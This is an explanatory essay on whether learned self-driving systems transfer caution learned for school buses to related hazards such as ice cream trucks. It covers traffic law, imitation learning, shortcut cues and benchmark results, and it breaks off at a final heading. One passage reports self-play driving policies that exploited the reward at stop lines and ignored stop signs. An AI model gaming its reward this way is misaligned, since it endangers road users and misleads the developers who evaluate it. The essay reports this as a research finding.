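# Whether learned driving systems carry caution learned for one special case over to related rare situations

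## What special-case caution is and what it would mean for it to transfer

A self-driving car shows special-case caution when it slows down, stops or keeps more distance because its software has recognised a particular thing, such as a stopped school bus, a child at the kerb or an ambulance. It is unclear whether that caution carries over to situations that share the danger but look different. For example, a child may step into the road from behind a school bus stopped with its stop arm out or an ice cream truck stopped with children around it, and a passing driver may not see the child in time. But the two vehicles look different, and in most of the United States the law treats them differently.

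### One danger, two rules

California's school bus rule, section 22454 in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, applies when a bus is loading or unloading schoolchildren with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Drivers from either direction must stop before passing and stay stopped until the lights and arm are no longer operating. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 25257* defines the arm as a device that extends from the side of the bus to signal other motorists not to pass. Section 22456, also on FindLaw, covers ice cream trucks. It opens with a finding that these trucks can increase the danger to children, but it places duties on the vendor and does not require passing drivers to stop. The truck must have "CHILDREN CROSSING" signs front and rear, and the vendor may not sell on a street with a speed limit above 25 mph or without a clear view of 200 feet each way.

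Some states require drivers to stop for ice cream trucks. In New Jersey, a driver must stop for one that is using its red lights and stop arm, and may then pass at no more than 15 mph, yielding to anyone on foot who is crossing to or from the truck (Justia, *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, 2023). Connecticut followed in 2021, after a Jeep struck and killed a ten-year-old boy. Connecticut House Democrats' *Tristan’s Law* lists the equipment, which includes flashing red lights and a stop arm like a school bus's. The act requires the operator to turn on the lights at least fifty feet before stopping to sell (Connecticut General Assembly, 2021). Such rules were uncommon at the time, though Detroit had tested one in a field trial decades earlier. New Haven Register's *Spurred by tragedy, ‘Tristan’s Law’ seeks to make CT ice cream trucks* cites a state count that found at least three states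 and 21 local governments with traffic rules for ice cream trucks.

These differences matter for transfer because they change which cues a car could be responding to. A cue is an observable feature that can trigger caution, such as flashing lights or a stop arm. In Connecticut, ice cream trucks have the same cues as school buses, so a car might stop for one simply because it stops for red lights and stop arms. Ice cream trucks in California lack those cues, so a car that slows for one is responding to something else.

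The ice cream truck is a realistic example. The Federal Highway Administration's *Crash-Type Manual for Pedestrians*, which draws on crashes in six states in the 1990s, counts 40 pedestrian crashes involving ice cream vendors (0.8% of the sample) and 22 involving school buses (0.4%). Children were over-represented in both groups. Serious or fatal injuries occurred in 32% of the school bus crashes and 21% of the ice cream vendor crashes. These counts are too small to show which vehicle is more dangerous, and they don't account for how often cars passed each kind. The school bus figure also comes from roads where drivers were already required to stop. Both vehicles are dangerous because of what crash investigators call a "dart-out", which *Appendix F*, a list of crash-typing definitions, describes as a pedestrian entering the road when something blocks the motorist's view until an instant before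 impact. The list has separate codes for dart-outs, school bus crashes and ice cream truck crashes, so it classifies crashes partly by the danger and partly by the vehicle. A driving system can also classify situations by either one.

### How a learned driving system works

A learned driving system is driving software in which perception, planning or both come from training on data rather than entirely from hand-written code. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar (a laser scanner) measures three-dimensional shape, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Perception turns these sensor signals into a description of the scene, including any vulnerable road users, meaning people outside a vehicle such as pedestrians, cyclists and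 road workers. Prediction estimates where everyone will move next. The driving policy turns the scene description and predictions into a path, a speed or control commands.

A system can fail to be cautious at any of these stages. Perception may label the ice cream truck as an ordinary van. Prediction may account for the children in view but not for the one behind the truck. Or perception and prediction may both be correct, and the policy may still not slow the car because in training it slowed only for stop arms.

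In a modular system, engineers build these stages separately. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this gives each part a clear objective and makes failures easier to locate, but that the connections between parts are brittle. A perception module can score well on detection and still pass on little that the planner needs. Engineers can also write a rule into such a system, for instance that the car must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out. That rule would not by itself change how the car behaves around ice cream trucks.

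An end-to-end model is one trained model that goes from sensor data to a planned path. It may still represent maps, objects and lanes internally, but Guan and colleagues call it end-to-end if training shapes all of these around the final driving behaviour. Most developers train such models largely by imitation, on recordings of human or expert driving. A recording shows that the driver stopped, but not why. The same clip of a car halting behind a school bus is consistent with stopping for red lights, for large yellow vehicles, or for places where children may appear. A model can learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason the action is right. For example, according to the survey, a model may rely on the car's current motion and underuse what the cameras show.

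Vision-language-action models build on a network already trained on images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives their general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (camera images, the vehicle's state, perhaps an instruction in words), F is the pretrained network, and H is the part that produces the action a. Some designs let the network drive directly, while others use its slower output to guide a faster planner. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes out a short chain of reasoning, and then produces a path for roughly the next six seconds, all in 99 milliseconds. Its stated motivation is that end-to-end models trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where examples are few. Pretraining is attractive for transfer because text and pictures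 from outside driving may already connect ice cream trucks with children, even if the driving data never did.

Commercial systems mix these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with a fast network that combines sensor data and a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' movements and generates paths, and a separate layer checks each path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane beside it may be clear, but the slower model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Tesla has replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the contrast between the two companies. So the name given to a system's design is weak evidence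 about where its caution comes from.

### Rare situations and how researchers test for them

The long tail is the many kinds of traffic situation that are each rare but together common. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated its share of Waymo's own driving logs. Automated filters reduced about 6.4 million miles to 6,888 miles of candidate scenes, around 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the driving. The categories include pedestrians, construction, odd objects on the road and special vehicles. An ice cream truck with children around it could fall under at least two of them.

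School buses, by contrast, are common enough that trouble with them is not an edge case, as Tech Brew (2026) points out. Yet Atlanta's schools had recorded nine illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles since May 2025, Education Week (2026) reported. Familiarity with a special case evidently does not guarantee caution even in that case.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights should count as an edge case. He sees remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle, as the unexpected solution for the long tail of rare situations, provided companies get serious about how well it works. It seems less promising for the ice cream truck. A car that has detected nothing unusual would not request advice, and there is no time to get any when a child steps out.

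Researchers test driving models in two main ways. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for a recorded scene, and researchers score that path against the recorded data. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what happens next, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the drive. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls this the more faithful measure of driving quality, but says that for safety reasons it is limited to simulation. Simulation can also supply scenes that are very rare on the road. For example, Waymo (2026) has a generator that can produce a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

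Open-loop and closed-loop tests agree to a fair extent. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight methods on one benchmark of each kind and found a rank correlation of 0.90, though eight is a small sample and some methods clearly changed rank. Progress along the route predicted closed-loop success much better (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45). Methods that gave up progress for safety lost points in the closed-loop test for driving slowly and running out of time. A careful model can therefore score worse than a hasty one, so an overall driving score is a poor measure of caution.

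### Four outcomes

Suppose a system has learned to be careful around stopped school buses. It could behave in four ways in a related situation, and *Fail2Drive*, a simulation benchmark by Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), has an example of each.

A driving system may remain cautious when something in a familiar category looks different. For example, it may still stop for a school bus with faded paint or snow covering part of its stop arm. In *Fail2Drive*, stickers, snow and similar textures on stop signs did not affect the stopping behaviour of three of the four strongest models.

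Caution may also transfer to a new category that poses the same danger, such as the ice cream truck, and this kind of transfer matters most here. The benchmark's nearest equivalent replaces crossing pedestrians with animals. Two models were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, and one of them tended to detect an animal as a pedestrian when it had clearly visible, human-like legs. That model may have treated a zebra as an odd-looking pedestrian, which would make the zebra a new appearance rather than a new category. Which of the two a case is depends on what the model has learned, and an observer cannot always tell from outside. Caution that transfers to a new category also need not take the same form. A car that waited for a California ice cream truck to fold away a stop arm would never move on. A sensible response would be to pass slowly, leaving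 more room and ready to brake, with New Jersey's 15 mph limit as a rough guide to speed.

Sometimes a driving model shows no caution. When Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the road completely with trucks, vans or hay bales, models that drove well elsewhere often failed to stop. In one case the model detected a vehicle in its way and still planned to drive at full speed, so better perception alone would not have helped.

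The remaining outcome is that a system is cautious when it doesn't need to be. One model swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centreline, apparently because the mailbox stood where traffic cones stand in a construction scene. A more everyday scene that could trigger unneeded caution is a pickup truck carrying traffic cones. *Drive Like a Human* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, on that scene. The model classified it as harmless, and its response added that slowing down for no reason could endanger traffic.

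### Two measures, and why they can disagree

The generalisation gap is the relative drop in performance between a familiar situation and a matched unfamiliar one:

G = (S_familiar − S_new) / S_familiar

S is a performance score. If a system scores 80 around stopped school buses and 76 around ice cream trucks (invented numbers), the gap G is (80 − 76) / 80 = 0.05, or 5%.

The transfer effect asks what the training on the special case contributed:

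E = C_new(trained on the special case) − C_new(not trained on it)

C measures caution in the related situation, such as how many miles per hour the car slows when passing an ice cream truck. To find E, we compare two copies of the same system whose training data differ only in whether stopped school buses are included. If the copy trained with school buses slows by 6 mph for the ice cream truck and the other slows by 1 mph (these numbers are also invented), E is 5 mph.

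The three systems below are invented, as are all their numbers.

| System | S_familiar | S_new | G | Slowing with bus training | Slowing without it | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 76 | 5% | 9 mph | 9 mph | 0 mph |
| Q | 80 | 56 | 30% | 6 mph | 1 mph | +5 mph |
| R | 80 | 40 | 50% | 2 mph | 4 mph | −2 mph |

System P has the smallest gap between its performance around school buses and around ice cream trucks, but it shows no transfer. Its training data included many ice cream trucks, so it learned about them separately, and removing the school buses from the data doesn't change how it drives around ice cream trucks. System Q does much worse around ice cream trucks than around buses, but most of the caution it does show around the trucks comes from the bus training. Bus training made system R worse around ice cream trucks, which can happen when a model learns from buses that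 a large stopped vehicle without a stop arm is safe to pass at speed.

Gaps are far easier to obtain, because anyone who can run a finished model can measure one, but they need careful interpretation. The unfamiliar scenes may just be harder. To check this, Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data. Its driving score fell by only 1.7%, so the new scenes were barely harder in themselves. A weak model can also have a tiny gap because its score was already low. The lowest-scoring model in their comparison went from 24.7 to 24.5, a drop of 0.8%, while another lost 16.5% and still scored 73.3. Finally, the benchmark's rules bar training on its own scenes but allow pretraining on outside data, which for a large model may already have included similar objects. Such a model would be in system P's situation, and the gap would not reveal this.

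The transfer effect deals with that problem, but measuring it requires training the system twice, and preferably repeating both runs several times, because even runs on identical data can differ by chance. For a commercial system, only the developer can do this. With a vision-language-action model, even the developer may be unable to remove every school bus from the pretraining data, in which case E covers only the driving data. C also needs a comparison scene, such as an empty parked van on a clear street. If school bus training makes the car pass both the ice cream truck and the empty van 5 mph slower, the car has only become slower around parked vehicles in general.

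## What learning theory predicts

Whether caution around school buses carries over to ice cream trucks depends on what the driving policy learned from the buses. Imitation learning adjusts the policy so that its planned paths match recorded ones as closely as possible on average. School buses barely affect that average, and even a policy that learns to stop for them may have learned a shortcut.

### How much a rare situation counts

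Imitation minimises a loss, which measures how far the policy's planned path is from the path the human driver took. Over all recorded driving, the loss is

L = Σ p_i L_i

where p_i is the fraction of recordings that show situation i, and L_i is the policy's average loss in that situation. If 3 of 10,000 recorded segments show a stopped school bus, p_i is 0.0003, and school buses get 0.03% of the weight. Suppose the policy's loss is 10 around school buses and 1 everywhere else. Cutting the school bus loss from 10 to 2 lowers the average by 0.0003 × 8 = 0.0024. Making ordinary driving about a quarter of one percent more accurate would lower it just as much.

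Large errors partly make up for rarity, because segments that the policy gets badly wrong usually change it more. If each school bus segment changed the policy 100 times as much as an ordinary one, school buses would account for about 3% of the change. But that influence shrinks as the policy improves, and it is irregular, because only about one in nine batches of 400 segments would contain a school bus.

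The loss also measures distance rather than how much harm an error would do. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar et al., 2026) points out that if hard braking makes up 2% of frames, it supplies a similarly small share of the training signal, although a missed brake is far more harmful than slightly inaccurate cruising. The paper's method checks how hard the human driver went on to brake or accelerate in each recording and gives rare manoeuvres a weight of up to 15. It then rescales all the weights to average 1, so that the loss as a whole doesn't grow. A weight of 15 would raise the school buses in the example from 0.03% to 0.45% of the total, and reaching 10% would take a weight of about 370.

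Sudhakar and colleagues combined reweighting with extra training on recognising traffic lights and stop lines. Overshooting the stop line at red lights fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, while false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. These figures don't separate the effects of reweighting and the extra training. An advantage of reweighting is that the weight depends on the braking and not its cause, so a recording of someone slowing for an ice cream truck would get the same extra weight as one of someone slowing for a bus. *CAPS* (2025) instead groups similar scenes automatically and samples the small groups more often.

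Developers can also collect more of the rare scenes. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted driving clips into 23 types and added examples of two types that their model handled badly, while keeping the total number of clips constant. Going from 4,972 to 21,836 examples of one type cut the error in the planned path by 32.9%, and going from 643 to 2,569 of the other cut it by 22.8%. They tested for improvement only on the type they had added, so the results show that a few thousand examples can help substantially with that type, but not whether they help in related situations.

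Adding driving of every kind works much more slowly. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple end-to-end model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and fitted its error with

error = ε + βx^c

where x is the amount of training data, ε is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and β and c are constants. They estimated c at about −0.4. According to the fit, improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Even these numbers may be optimistic, since earlier fits had mostly underestimated the data needed. At a frequency of 0.03%, the first 4,000 hours would include 1.2 hours of stopped school buses. A larger network helped more, matching the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours.

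Lower error also didn't reliably mean better driving. In closed-loop highway simulation, training Naumann and colleagues' model on more than 256 hours of data didn't increase the distance it drove before leaving the road. Zheng and colleagues' fit implies that open-loop error falls by about 12% with each doubling of the data, but the closed-loop safety score improved quickly at first and then more slowly. However, a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues, which *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises, found closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests.

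### Which cue the caution attaches to

A toy example shows how caution can end up attached to the wrong cue. Suppose a policy sets its caution, from 0 to 1, as

caution = w1·yellow + w2·flashing + w3·(people near a stopped vehicle)

Each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and training sets the weights. The training data contain school buses, which have all three cues and a correct caution of 1, and ordinary scenes, which have no cues and a correct caution of 0. Any weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly, so the policy could put all the weight on yellow or all of it on people.

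The minimum-norm fit is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Training reaches it here if the weights start at zero, because the three cues always occur together, so every training step raises their weights equally. Each weight ends up at 1/3. A white ice cream truck with children around it but no flashing lights has only the people cue, so it gets a third of the caution.

| Training data | Yellow | Flashing | People | Caution for the ice cream truck |
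|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses and ordinary scenes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Plus yellow vehicles that need no caution | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Plus harmless flashing lights as well | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding scenes with yellow vehicles that need no caution, such as parked taxis, forces the weight on yellow to 0, so the flashing and people cues share the remaining weight. Adding harmless flashing lights, such as those on a shop sign, then forces the weight on flashing to 0 and leaves only the people cue. The ice cream truck now gets full caution, although none of the added scenes contains one. Adding another million school buses, or giving the buses more weight in training, would have changed nothing because the policy already fits them perfectly. Reweighting and extra data can teach a policy to stop for school buses, but they change which cues it stops for only if they bring in scenes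 where some of the cues appear without the others.

The toy model leaves out a good deal. It gives the policy three ready-made cues of equal strength, whereas a real network has to find them in sensor data, where a big yellow bus is easier to detect than a child half hidden behind it. If yellow registered twice as strongly as the other cues, the ice cream truck would get only a sixth of the caution in the first row of the table. The toy model also adds the cues up, while a real network can respond to combinations of them. Even a third of the caution could mean gentle braking or none at all. The model also ignores the rest of the training data. Examples of pedestrians stepping into the road elsewhere may make a policy more careful around people, but it will see far more pedestrians who stay on the pavement, which may make it less careful.

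### Shortcuts and causal confusion

When several rules fit the training data, a network may learn one that fails on other data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Testing on similar pictures can't show which of these rules a network has learned. For the same reason, a driving policy's good record around school buses is weak evidence of how it will behave around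 ice cream trucks.

Geirhos and colleagues also argue that much larger datasets don't get rid of shortcuts, because systematic biases remain in the data. The network's design matters too, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have used location in this case.

In driving, the misleading cue can be a result of the action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a policy whose input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can learn to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings well, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so nothing prompts it to start. The researchers tested this idea in video games and simple control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. The policies predicted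 the expert's choices almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. In actual play, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' earlier driving results from a realistic video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, yet it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a policy with random sets of inputs hidden, then found which inputs to hide by letting the policy act or by asking an expert. According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), de Haan's team used simplified settings for their demonstrations and added the misleading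 cue on purpose.

Later work has not settled the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews several forms of it, including driving policies that learn to keep the car stopped when its speed is zero. Each form has needed its own fix or laborious querying of an expert during training, and the paper says no one has shown that a fix for one form works for another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) edited real driving frames and found that making a scene look like night affected every tested policy's plans more than a nearby pedestrian did. If a scene's appearance can affect plans more than a person in it does, a policy's caution may well depend on other surface features too.

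### Scenes that separate the cues

The toy example suggests adding scenes in which the cues do not occur together. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, did something like this with ReCogDrive, a vision-language-action model. They inserted computer-generated pedestrians and cars into real scenes, directly in the vehicle's path, and trained the model to brake for them. Because the model might learn to brake at any trace of editing, they also inserted the same objects 4 metres to the side and trained it to drive past as the human driver had. A third of the training scenes had objects in the path, a third had them to the side, and a third were unedited. They trained only the part of the model that produces the planned path.

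To measure the reaction, they compared the model's plans with and without the inserted object in view. Originally, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points. After only 276 training steps, it raised the share by 41.4 points. The model had not slowed down everywhere. In unedited versions of the test scenes, it shortened its planned drive by a fifth or more in 0.9% of cases, and its score on ordinary driving fell from 86.2 to 86.0.

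The braking also transferred to animals, which were not in the training scenes. For camels, horses, cows, deer and sheep, the improvement was 28.1 points, compared with 0.1 before the extra training. The generalisation gap is about 32% and the transfer effect is about 28 points, so the model behaves much like the invented system Q. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the original model did not get the same amount of extra training on ordinary scenes. It also can't show how much of the success came from the harmless scenes.

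An animal in the lane is an easier case than an ice cream truck. The animal blocks the road, while the truck stands beside it and the danger is a child who may not be visible yet. Scenes labelled harmless could even reduce caution here, because they train the model to drive normally past a pedestrian standing 4 metres from its path, which is about where a child queuing for ice cream might be. Contrasting data therefore helps only if developers label the right scenes as harmless.

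Such data has also helped in image classification. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) trained a classifier on images altered so that they plausibly belonged to a different class. On bird photographs with strong misleading correlations, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 12% higher than with ordinary training. Hiding the shortcut from the model takes less effort. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that the driving model ChauffeurNet was trained this way, with the car's past motion randomly dropped from its inputs.

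Developers can also generate whole scenes that recordings lack. *RiskStage* (2026) fine-tuned three end-to-end models on mixtures of ordinary and generated hazardous scenes, and closed-loop driving improved in all three. *M4World* (2026) generated clips of a truck hauling trees. With these clips in its training data, a perception model detected more such trucks and detected everything else about as well as before. But someone first had to know that tree-hauling trucks were a problem. Developers usually define such cases one by one, so covering the long tail of rare situations is slow unless what a model learns from one case helps with others.

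### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for the results of its driving, such as making progress or avoiding a collision, rather than for matching recorded driving. In principle this ties caution to the danger itself, because the policy gets the same penalty for hitting a child whether the child came from behind a school bus or an ice cream truck.

A policy can only learn from actions it tries. Theodoridis and colleagues checked this on 300 hazardous scenes by sampling 32 plans for each from the version of ReCogDrive from before its reinforcement learning stage. The training method reinforces plans that score above their group's average, so the policy learns nothing when all 32 score the same. Scores differed in only 26.3% of the groups, and training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3%. For cars blocking the road, scores never differed. ReCogDrive's original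 reinforcement learning stage, which used mostly ordinary scenes, had weakened its reactions. At low speeds, the improvement from seeing a car in its path fell from 4.88 points to 3.29, while its score on ordinary driving rose from 86.5 to 90.8.

Self-play addresses the shortage of hard situations by training a policy among copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so encounters get harder without anyone designing them. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) also rewarded half of the vehicles for getting into situations where their neighbours were unsure what to do. Without further training, the resulting policy scored 82.39% on an unfamiliar dataset, compared with 78.03% for ordinary self-play. On another, it scored 99.12%, compared with 97.97%.

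*DriveZero* (2026), however, found no consistent advantage of self-play over training a single vehicle in traffic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports policies that exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Relying on others to cooperate would be especially dangerous around children. Self-play mostly produces difficult encounters with other vehicles, and if no child ever runs out from behind a truck in the simulator, the policy gets no direct training for that situation.

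### Leaving one kind of hazard out of training

Most tests on unfamiliar scenes, including the one by Gerstenecker and colleagues, do not vary the training data, so they cannot measure transfer. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have trained a model with and without school buses and then tested it on ice cream trucks. Two studies from November 2026 left other kinds of events out of training and got very different results.

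*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that emerge from behind traffic, a hazard close to the dart-out danger that the two vehicles share. The researchers inserted these hazards into recorded driving and trained a planner called LatentDriver on a mix of safe-response demonstrations and ordinary recordings. A control version got the same amount of training on ordinary recordings alone. In 484 tests where the car could still avoid a collision after the hazard appeared, the control collided in 78.4% and the planner trained with demonstrations in 23.7%.

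They then removed all demonstrations of one kind of hazard and tested the planner on that kind. The table gives the fall in collisions compared with the control, in percentage points.

| Hazard tested | Tests | Trained on all three kinds | Trained without the tested kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 216 | 56.2 | 52.2 |
| Cyclists | 213 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| Vehicles | 55 | 45.4 | 24.2 |

Demonstrations with cyclists and vehicles gave the planner over 90% of the benefit for pedestrians, but demonstrations with pedestrians and cyclists gave it only about half of the benefit for vehicles. This is the most direct evidence so far that caution can transfer between hazards, and it fits the idea that transfer is stronger between similar ones.

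The result is less impressive than it looks for several reasons. The ordinary recordings still included the hazard that the demonstrations left out, so pedestrians were not new to the planner. The planner also uses a list of road users and their positions instead of camera images, which avoids much of the problem of recognising unfamiliar objects. The versions whose demonstrations left out a hazard were trained for fewer steps, and 55 vehicle tests is a small sample.

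A bigger concern is that the planner trained on all the demonstrations drove more slowly even with no hazard present, covering 58.4 metres in eight seconds while the control covered 71.1. When Ma and colleagues slowed the control down to cover the same distance, it achieved 57% of the reduction in collisions. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be general slowing, which would also occur beside an empty parked van. However, the slowed control rarely responded safely, so the demonstrations taught the planner more than to drive slowly.

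Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DriveStreamBench*, found almost no transfer, though they measured alerts rather than driving. They trained a vision-language model to watch driving video and give an alert when it saw a particular event, such as the car ahead braking, a traffic light changing or a pedestrian crossing. The score reflects both timely alerts and silence when nothing has happened. Training raised the average score over five kinds of event from 30.3% to 62.1%. But when they left out one kind at a time, the score on the omitted kind averaged 0.8% and never exceeded 2.0%. The model had learned to stay silent unless it saw an event it had trained on, so it did far worse on the omitted events than it had before any training, as in the invented system R.

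The two results are compatible. Slowing down is the right response to every hazard in *OnCue*, whereas a changing traffic light and a braking car share neither a danger nor a visual cue. *DriveStreamBench* does include one pair of events with a shared danger, namely pedestrians or cyclists crossing and people or vehicles suddenly appearing from a hidden area. No training video showed a sudden appearance, but the model scored 26.3% on these events after training on all five others, and 0 when the crossing videos were left out. The crossing videos thus seem to have helped, although the model had scored 62.2% before training, and only 99 of the test clips contained a sudden appearance.

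Scale may also affect how well a policy combines things it learned separately. Zheng and colleagues left two kinds of manoeuvre out of the training data, including steering around obstacles on a highway. With 50,000 training clips, the model's error was clearly larger on the omitted manoeuvres than on similar ones. With 2 million, the difference was much smaller, and the model handled highway obstacles better than some manoeuvres it had trained on. The researchers suggest that it combined high-speed driving with steering around obstacles at low speed. A large enough policy might likewise combine what it learned about parked trucks with what it learned about children near the road. However, the test was open-loop and measured how closely the model matched human paths, not how careful it was.

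## What developers' documents say about how caution is triggered

Developers can decide what should make a car cautious and build something to detect it, rather than leaving caution to training. A patent, two company statements and several federal investigations describe how they have done this. Most of these documents concern older systems, whose triggers for caution are easier to identify than those of an end-to-end model.

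### Google's school bus detector

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, applied for a patent on detecting school buses on 13 March 2014 and received it on 8 March 2016, according to The Drive's *After Google’s Self-Driving Car Hits a Bus, Company Awarded Patent*. Ferguson and Lo (2016), in *Bus Detection For An Autonomous Vehicle*, describe the method in a follow-up application:

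1. The software draws a box around each vehicle in the camera image and discards any vehicle that is too big for a preset box.
2. It compares the remaining vehicles with a school bus 35 to 40 feet long and discards those that are too small.
3. It divides the image of the vehicle into sections and compares the colour of each with school bus orange. If enough sections match, it can conclude that the vehicle is a school bus.
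4. If size and colour don't settle the matter, it looks for a stop sign, the word "SCHOOL", flashing lights or people nearby. Each of these raises its confidence.
5. The car then receives instructions to drive more cautiously and to look for a stop sign or pedestrians.

This order saves computing time, because the software can drop most vehicles without examining them closely. It would also drop most ice cream trucks, which are much shorter than 35 feet, before checking for children around them. The method at first uses people near a stopped vehicle only as evidence that the vehicle is a school bus. Another part of the software might still slow the car for children near an ice cream truck, but without any help from the bus detector.

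Ferguson and Lo also claim a more flexible version, in which matching features raise a score and the software decides that the vehicle is a school bus once the score passes a threshold. A Connecticut ice cream truck, with its flashing lights and stop arm, might get a fairly high score. But the score represents the likelihood that the vehicle is a school bus, so a more accurate detector would score the truck lower and be less likely to trigger caution around it or other vehicles that nobody listed.

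Ferguson and Lo say they detect school buses because different rules may apply near them. They mention pedestrians but not children. Korosec (2016), in *Google Files School Bus Detection Patent for Self-Driving Cars*, inferred from the patent that Google was teaching its software to be more careful around children. That is a reasonable guess, but the method would work the same if school buses carried only adults.

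About three weeks before Google received the patent, one of its cars hit a city bus. Nobody was hurt. According to GeekWire, the car and its driver had both wrongly predicted that the bus would let them merge. Several outlets noted the irony, but Government Technology's *Google Awarded Bus Detection for an Autonomous Vehicle Patent* points out that the bus was not a school bus. The patented method is supposed to reject city buses, so it did not fail here. The collision does illustrate the method's limit, because recognising a school bus does not help a car predict whether a city bus will give way.

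A patent also doesn't show what a company's cars do. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 federal regulators were still investigating whether Waymo had fixed the problem behind its 2025 school bus recall.

### Children and strange scenes

Google also described a trigger based on people instead of vehicles. Waymo's *Making sure our software won't get spooked by vampires* (2015), originally a Google statement, says the company asked visiting children in Halloween costumes to stand around its parked cars to give the sensors and software practice at recognising them. The cars drive more cautiously when they detect children, in costume or not, because children may suddenly run across the road and parked cars easily hide them. The project was still small, with 48 cars on public streets, according to *Google's Self-Driving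 Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015).

This trigger could work for an ice cream truck even if nobody had listed ice cream trucks, because detecting the children queuing beside it would be enough. Practice with costumes also helps the software recognize children in a wider range of appearances. But the software has to detect at least one child, so a child completely hidden by the truck cannot set off the trigger, even though Google gives hidden children as a reason for caution.

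In a 2019 Halloween post, Waymo described two triggers for caution. Its cars drive more conservatively around children, whom it expects to be less predictable than adults. They also slow down when the system recognises something strange, such as a group of people dressed as dinosaurs dancing on a corner. Waymo doesn't explain how the system recognises strangeness. A common method is to measure how much a scene differs from the training data and drive more cautiously when the difference is large.

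If a system reacts to unfamiliarity, developers don't have to anticipate every rare scene, such as dancing dinosaurs. However, it can be cautious in strange but harmless scenes and fail to react to familiar dangers. Ice cream trucks are common on summer streets, and each one in the training data makes the next less unfamiliar. More data could therefore weaken this trigger around ice cream trucks, unless the driving policy also learns from the same recordings to be careful near them.

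The table shows which triggers would respond if each worked as described.

| Scene | School bus detector | Children | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus, no children in view | Yes | No | No |
| Ice cream truck with children queuing | No | Yes | Only if such scenes are rare in training |
| Ice cream truck hiding the only child | No | No | Only if such scenes are rare in training |
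| Adults dancing in dinosaur costumes | No | No | Yes |

Both statements are publicity, and they omit how much the cars slow down and how reliably they recognise a child. Caution around children also does not prevent every collision. A Waymo car struck a child near a Santa Monica school in 2026, as KQED reported in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

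### Cruise and children

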